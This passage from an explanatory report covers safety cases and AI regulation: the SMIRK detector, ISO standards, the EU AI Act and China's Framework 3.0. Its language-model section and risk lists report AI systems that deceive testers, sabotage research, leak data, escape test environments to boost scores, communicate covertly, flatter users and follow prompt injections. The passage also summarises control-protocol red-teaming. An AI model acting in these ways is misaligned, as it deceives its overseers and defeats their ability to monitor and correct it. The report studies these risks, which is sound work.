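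Other exclusions are harder to notice because they are assumptions. The team rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can brake, which assumes that the driver is paying attention. It expected other systems in the car to handle large animals. It also gave every pedestrian the same radar signal and every object a different, simple one. The team acknowledged that more realistic signals might have changed the results.

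### Evidence from a simulator

The most obvious objection to SMIRK's case is that it relies on simulation. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that the test environment is sufficiently like the one where the system will operate. SMIRK meets this requirement easily because it operates in the same simulator, but a real car would need new evidence. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes hardly varied, and they contained only what the team had put there. The detector therefore had few chances to mistake a signpost or a shadow for a person. Borg and colleagues also found in earlier work that similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators.

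The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US report on current practice and research needs, lists the move from simulation to reality as a cause of distribution shift, but accepts that developers often need simulated data for rare and dangerous events. It also doubts filters like SMIRK's. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it can fail to distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones if they differ only in features it never learned. Developers can test a filter on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones the system will encounter. SMIRK's cubes and pyramids poorly represent the unfamiliar objects found on a country road.

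The National Academies recommend a more cautious response to uncertainty. A car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may also give the camera a better view. SMIRK cannot do this because it either brakes at full power or does nothing. Slowing gently would have protected the construction worker better, and would have been less dangerous than full ghost braking if the object had turned out to be a box.

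### Confirmation bias

A team that sets out to show that its system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Leveson, whose theory underlies STPA, has criticised safety cases for this reason. The published table included the construction worker's results, but the discussion was about children. This fits Leveson's criticism, although it could also have been a simple oversight.

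One remedy is to have independent people challenge the work. Hawkins and colleagues want verification testers to try to break the model, and to be more independent when the danger is greater. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team with its own data, and suggest having several teams write the requirements independently to see whether they agree. SMIRK's verification was only partly independent. A separate company ran it, but that company belonged to the same project. The three people who decided that SMIRK had passed two of the main system tests came from the organisations that had developed the model.

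Another remedy is to write counter-arguments into the case. For each claim, someone states how it could be false, and the claim stands only if there is evidence to answer the objection. An obvious objection to SMIRK's filter is that it might reject people whose clothes are missing from the training data. To answer this, the team would have had to calculate the miss rate within 50 m for each figure. The team could then have added workers to the training data, changed the filter or excluded roadworks from the operational domain.

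Data from cars in use can help developers correct errors that both they and their challengers missed. The National Academies want developers to keep detecting new kinds of object, collecting examples and retraining the system. This works only if the car records the right cases. SMIRK's filter could log every object it rejects, and a person could check how many were pedestrians. But this log would omit any pedestrian the detector failed to detect, so the developers would also need to review near misses and a random sample of ordinary driving.

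### Standards since 2022

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has since made arguments of this kind part of the guidance on AI in cars. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions. It sets out principles for a safety argument specific to each project, with sections on virtual and physical testing, field data and periodic re-evaluation of the argument. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. A manufacturer therefore still has to choose and defend its own equivalent of SMIRK's 7%. By February 2026, ISO had already listed the document for revision.

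Guidance for other industries is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard a machine controlled by AI, and using AI to design safety functions. A planned series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this into requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, it will also cover how security threats can affect safety, which ISO 21448 leaves out. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

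The National Academies also cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. But they conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training favours common situations over rare ones. They want developers to set and verify a separate accuracy level for each scenario. Testing SMIRK on a scenario with road workers would have revealed the 9%.

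### Safety cases for language models

Researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for language models, mostly for hypothetical deployments. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider an agent that a company uses internally, and argue that it will not leak confidential data even if it tries. The main evidence is a test in which a red team builds versions of the model that try to leak data in a simulated workplace. The argument also requires that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the test.

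*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that might sabotage its company's AI research. The company would train the agent through debates in which models point out flaws in each other's answers. The case depends on claims that success in these debates makes the agent mostly honest, that it stays honest once deployed, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Buhl and colleagues present these as open research problems.

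Both sketches have the same structure as SMIRK's case, but the method is harder to apply to them. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, where a tester can compare each output with a right answer. Honesty has no measure as clear as whether a box around a pedestrian is close enough to the correct one. The operational domain of a general-purpose agent is also much larger, and SMIRK's case already needed 34 documents to cover one pedestrian on one kind of road.

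Test results are also weaker evidence for some language models than for SMIRK. SMIRK cannot detect whether an image belongs to a test, but models such as GPT-6 Astra sometimes generate text saying that they might be in one. A developer would have to show that such a model behaves just as well when it treats the situation as real.

The choice of the top claim matters as much as the evidence. Both sketches are about agents that might work against their company, so neither would have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

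Even an incomplete safety case can be useful if it states its assumptions clearly enough to check. A safety case for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would have had to state that the agents could not communicate with one another, and a reviewer could have tested that assumption before the agents found their message board.

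## Official frameworks written for AI: the EU AI Act and China's Framework 3.0

The safety case for the SMIRK braking system was voluntary, and its developers chose their own limits. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes part of this work compulsory. Its duties apply even when no personal data or attacker is involved, so they cover some failures that privacy assessments and security analyses miss. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2026, covers a wider range of systems and risks but is not binding.

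### Who must do what under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most assessment duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is generally high-risk if Annex III lists its purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or triaging emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if other EU law requires an independent check of the product it forms or helps keep safe, such as a medical device. Cars have their own approval rules, so the duties below do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector built into a car.

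Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use, through a process close to a hazard analysis. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, and updates the estimates with what it learns from monitoring. It then takes measures to reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

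Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, which is the closest the article comes to addressing distribution shift. The system must also resist attackers. The article is more specific about this requirement, naming poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

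Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. It applies to public bodies and private companies providing public services when they use most kinds of Annex III system, and to banks and insurers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, who will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It does not have to measure anything. It sends the result to the market surveillance authority. If the deployer's data protection impact assessment already covers some of these points, the new assessment supplements it.

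Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to METR (2025), commitments 2 to 4 of the code cover risk assessment, and commitments 5 and 6 cover mitigation.

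### Duties in force in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

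| Duty | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | In force since February 2025; new bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 55) | Providers of the largest models | In force since August 2025; the EU's AI Office can impose fines since August 2026 |
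| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers of chatbots | In force since August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content (Article 50) | Providers | In force, after a postponement to 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 15 for Annex III systems | Providers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Some deployers of Annex III systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15 for AI in regulated products | Providers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

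The duties most relevant to robustness are therefore not yet in force, except for the largest models. High-risk systems that reach the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A change in the patient population, like the one that disrupted Michigan's sepsis model, would not end an older model's exemption.

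### Robustness thresholds in draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The Act does not specify what level of robustness is "appropriate". The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline and then adopted a faster procedure, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains that the Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only when standards and other support were available. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so providers could have to comply before all the standards are finished.

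In December 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) issued a draft international standard, DIS 24029-3, for comment. It covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and gives an idea of what a robustness standard can contain. Following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

The organisation first describes the domain in which it intends to use the system. In-domain robustness is how well the system performs under unusual conditions within that domain, including adversarial examples, and out-of-distribution robustness is how well it performs outside the domain. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem and Austrian German is out of distribution. A change in the mix of speakers, such as from equal numbers of men and women to 80% men, also counts as out of distribution.

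One method is to measure how much performance drops between the expected conditions P and the new conditions Q. In terms of error rates, the system passes if

L(Q) − L(P) < t,

where t is a threshold that the organisation sets before the test. With more night images, the pedestrian detector's error rate rose by 7.2 percentage points, so it fails if t is 5 points and passes if t is 10. ISO/IEC requires the organisation to base the threshold on the task and on good practice, and to justify it in writing, but gives no values.

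A system can perform badly and still show only a small drop. A detector that erred on 20% of images both by day and by night would show no drop. The average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose the speech recogniser errs on 4% of men's sentences and 10% of women's, which averages 7% with equal numbers of each. The rate falls to 5.2% with 80% men and rises to 8.8% with 80% women. Both changes are 1.8 points, so the system passes if the threshold is 2 points, even though it gets one in ten of the women's sentences wrong. ISO/IEC classes measurements by subgroup as analysis of performance rather than robustness, so an assessor who wants them has to plan them separately.

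Another method is to change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error, and count how often the answer changes. The earlier flattery test with paired business plans uses this method, since the user's opinion should not change the model's assessment of a plan. The draft therefore provides a usable way to test for at least one behavioural failure, provided that testers know to look for it.

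The organisation can also set a maximum probability of failure. If it allows one failure in 1,000 cases, it needs about 3,000 random tests without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Simulation methods designed for rare events can reduce the number of tests needed. The draft also suggests treating consistently confident predictions as a sign of robustness, which is risky because a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

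After release, the organisation must regularly collect data representative of actual use and apply the same thresholds again, more often when the risk is higher. It should also retest a model after moving it to hardware with different numerical precision.

### China's three kinds of risk

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework divides risks by where they come from. Inherent risks arise from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. Secondary risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include AI escaping human control.

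The inherent risks include most of the failures in the earlier cases. TC260 lists invented output, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks and unexpected behaviour as model risks. Unexpected behaviour covers models that seek permissions without authorisation or deceive their testers, and a box mentions models that broke out of a test into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also notes that the safety mechanisms of closed models are hard for outsiders to audit, and that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open models. It classes false statements about people as a data risk, much as European privacy law does.

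China's Framework 3.0 covers robustness in a single sentence, which combines changing surroundings with malicious interference, though a tester has to separate the two. The inherent risks it lists also include foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. These controls can harm a developer, but they are a different kind of problem from a model that misjudges a patient.

TC260 grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matches measures to the grade. The grading principles, which have their own appendix, date from the 2025 version, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Scale matters because a rare failure can still harm many people. A chatbot that seriously harms one in a million of its 500 million weekly users harms 500 people a week. A triage model that gives a dangerously low priority to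 1% of 50,000 patients a year puts 500 people at risk annually. The EU's high-risk list includes the triage model because of its purpose, but it doesn't include a general chatbot, however many people use it.

Version 3.0 gives agents and robots their own headings. For agents, the main text distinguishes risks from identity and permissions, planning, the tools an agent calls, and its memory. A planted email that steers an assistant could involve all four, for example if the assistant stores the instruction and acts on it later. The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages, explains how to manage agent risks.

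The categories overlap, however. An agent that attacks another company while pursuing a legitimate task is both an inherent risk (unexpected behaviour) and an application risk (an autonomous cyberattack). If people can't stop the agent, it is also a secondary risk. An organisation that assigned each category to a different team would need to decide which team investigates such an incident.

The framework is guidance and not law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explained that regulators may still use it as a benchmark, so companies have reason to follow it before they have to. China also has binding rules, such as its 2023 measures on generative AI services. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China's national radio (央广网), describes a system in which companies carry out assessments, third parties verify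 them and regulators make spot checks. An official quoted there said that there was still no routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards. An assessor would need those tests to grade many of the inherent risks.

### The voluntary US framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its setting), measure, and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should check that a system is valid, reliable, safe, secure and resilient in conditions like those it will operate in. The organisation chooses its own metrics and limits and does not have to show them to anyone. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan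 called for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Other laws can still give the framework legal effect. Texas, for example, gives companies that follow it some protection in court.

### A hospital triage model

Suppose that, after the postponed duties have taken effect, a public hospital in the EU buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so Articles 9, 15 and 27 all apply.

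| Question | Who must answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the model give patients the wrong priority? | Provider, under Article 15 |
| Can someone tamper with its inputs or training data? | Provider, under Article 15 |
| Which patients could it harm, and how? | Provider under Article 9, hospital under Article 27 |
| Will staff notice its mistakes? | Provider designs the means of supervision, hospital supplies trained staff |
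| Has it become less accurate since the purchase? | Provider monitors, hospital watches its operation and reports problems |
| Does it work on this hospital's own patients? | Nobody clearly |

The Act comes close to answering the last question. The provider must use data that take account of the setting where it intends the system to be used, and the hospital must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. Neither has an explicit duty to test the model on the hospital's own patients, with its alerts hidden from staff, before staff rely on it, even though the sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals.

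The fundamental rights impact assessment may not close this gap, because the deployer bases it partly on the provider's information. If the instructions state that the model recognises 90% of urgent cases, the hospital can copy that figure into its assessment, even if the provider measured it on younger patients in another country. The sensible solution is to require a silent trial in the purchase contract, because checking the accuracy takes both the provider's knowledge of the model and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patients.

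Calculating the model's errors for each ethnic group can require sensitive data. The Omnibus makes this somewhat easier by extending the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A medical model's deadline and obligations depend heavily on how the law classifies it. National Law Review counts medical devices among the regulated products with a later deadline, but a triage model may be both a medical device and an Annex III system. A provider who is unsure which date applies should plan for the earlier one. A sepsis model for patients already on the ward is probably high-risk only as a medical device. Article 27 would then not require the hospital to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, even though a missed case can be just as deadly as in triage.

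### A general chatbot

A chatbot for everyday questions is not a high-risk system, so its provider has no duties under Articles 9 and 15. If the chatbot runs on one of the largest models, Article 55 applies to that model. The code of practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An agent breaking out of its test environment falls under at least one of these.

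It is less clear whether Article 55 covers flattery. The GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people and could affect their health, which fits part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a small, weak model can flatter its users too. A provider could reasonably argue that flattery is an ordinary quality problem, though a regulator could reply that persuasive skill and enormous reach turn it into harmful manipulation.

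Article 5 might apply instead, since it bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. It is unclear whether flattery learned by accident from user ratings would count. Even if it does, a ban doesn't specify which tests a provider should run before release.

TC260's list of model risks has no entry for flattery either, although its entry for behaviour that departs from expectations is broad enough to include it. TC260's entry on robots mentions emotional dependence and manipulation, so it is also worth reading when assessing a text chatbot.

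Prompt injection is also only partly covered. The provider of a very large model must protect the model itself, for example against theft, but the main asset at risk in EchoLeak was the customer's files. Article 15 would require resistance to such attacks if the chatbot were high-risk. For an ordinary office assistant, the customer must rely on the security duties in data protection law, which cover only personal data. None of the assessment duties described here requires anyone to measure how often the assistant misreads the notice period in a contract, as it did in the earlier example.

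If a hospital starts using the chatbot for triage, it becomes the system's provider under Article 25, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. It then takes on the duties in Articles 9 and 15. The original provider normally has to supply information and help, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A hospital that ignored such a restriction would have to demonstrate the robustness of a model that it did not train and that its supplier can replace at any time. This is a good reason not to use the chatbot for triage, but a nurse who privately asks it which patient to see first may not know the rule exists.

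### Burden and vagueness

Critics object that the duties are too burdensome, especially for small companies and for organisations that already write other assessments. A hospital with a new triage model may need a DPIA, a fundamental rights impact assessment and a security review, while its supplier must also meet medical device rules. Staff who spend weeks describing the same system repeatedly have less time to test it.

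Supporters can reply that the Act allows much of this work to be shared. Deployers can reuse their DPIAs and earlier assessments of similar uses, and providers can combine Article 9 with the risk management required by other EU laws. The Omnibus also added relief for particular sectors. Companies can also try out a system under official supervision in a regulatory sandbox, to learn what is needed before paying for a full assessment. China's framework also promotes sandboxes, and EU countries now have until August 2027 to set them up.

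The EU's main response to the burden is postponement, which is a poor remedy. It reduces paperwork for a year or two, but a hospital that installs a triage model during that time still exposes its patients to the same errors. Shortening the descriptions and keeping the tests would be better, since all the assessments can share the test results.

The other objection is that terms such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "as resilient as possible" let providers decide what they must achieve. The usual reply is that no single figure could suit both a triage model and a tool that sorts job applications, and that standards will add the detail. This is only partly convincing, because the Act refers providers to standards, but ISO/IEC's draft leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation. A provider could follow both and still choose a threshold because its model already meets it.

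Fixing the threshold in advance and justifying it in writing makes that harder, because a regulator can ask where the number came from. Outsiders can also compare documents, even vaguely worded ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from other high-risk industries, to establish what each company had committed itself to. Regulators could compare the thresholds in providers' Article 9 files in the same way, product by product. If nine makers of triage models allow 2% of urgent patients to be ranked too low and a tenth allows 8%, the tenth should have to explain why. These files mostly go to the authorities, not the public, so a hospital choosing between the ten would have to ask each maker for its figure.
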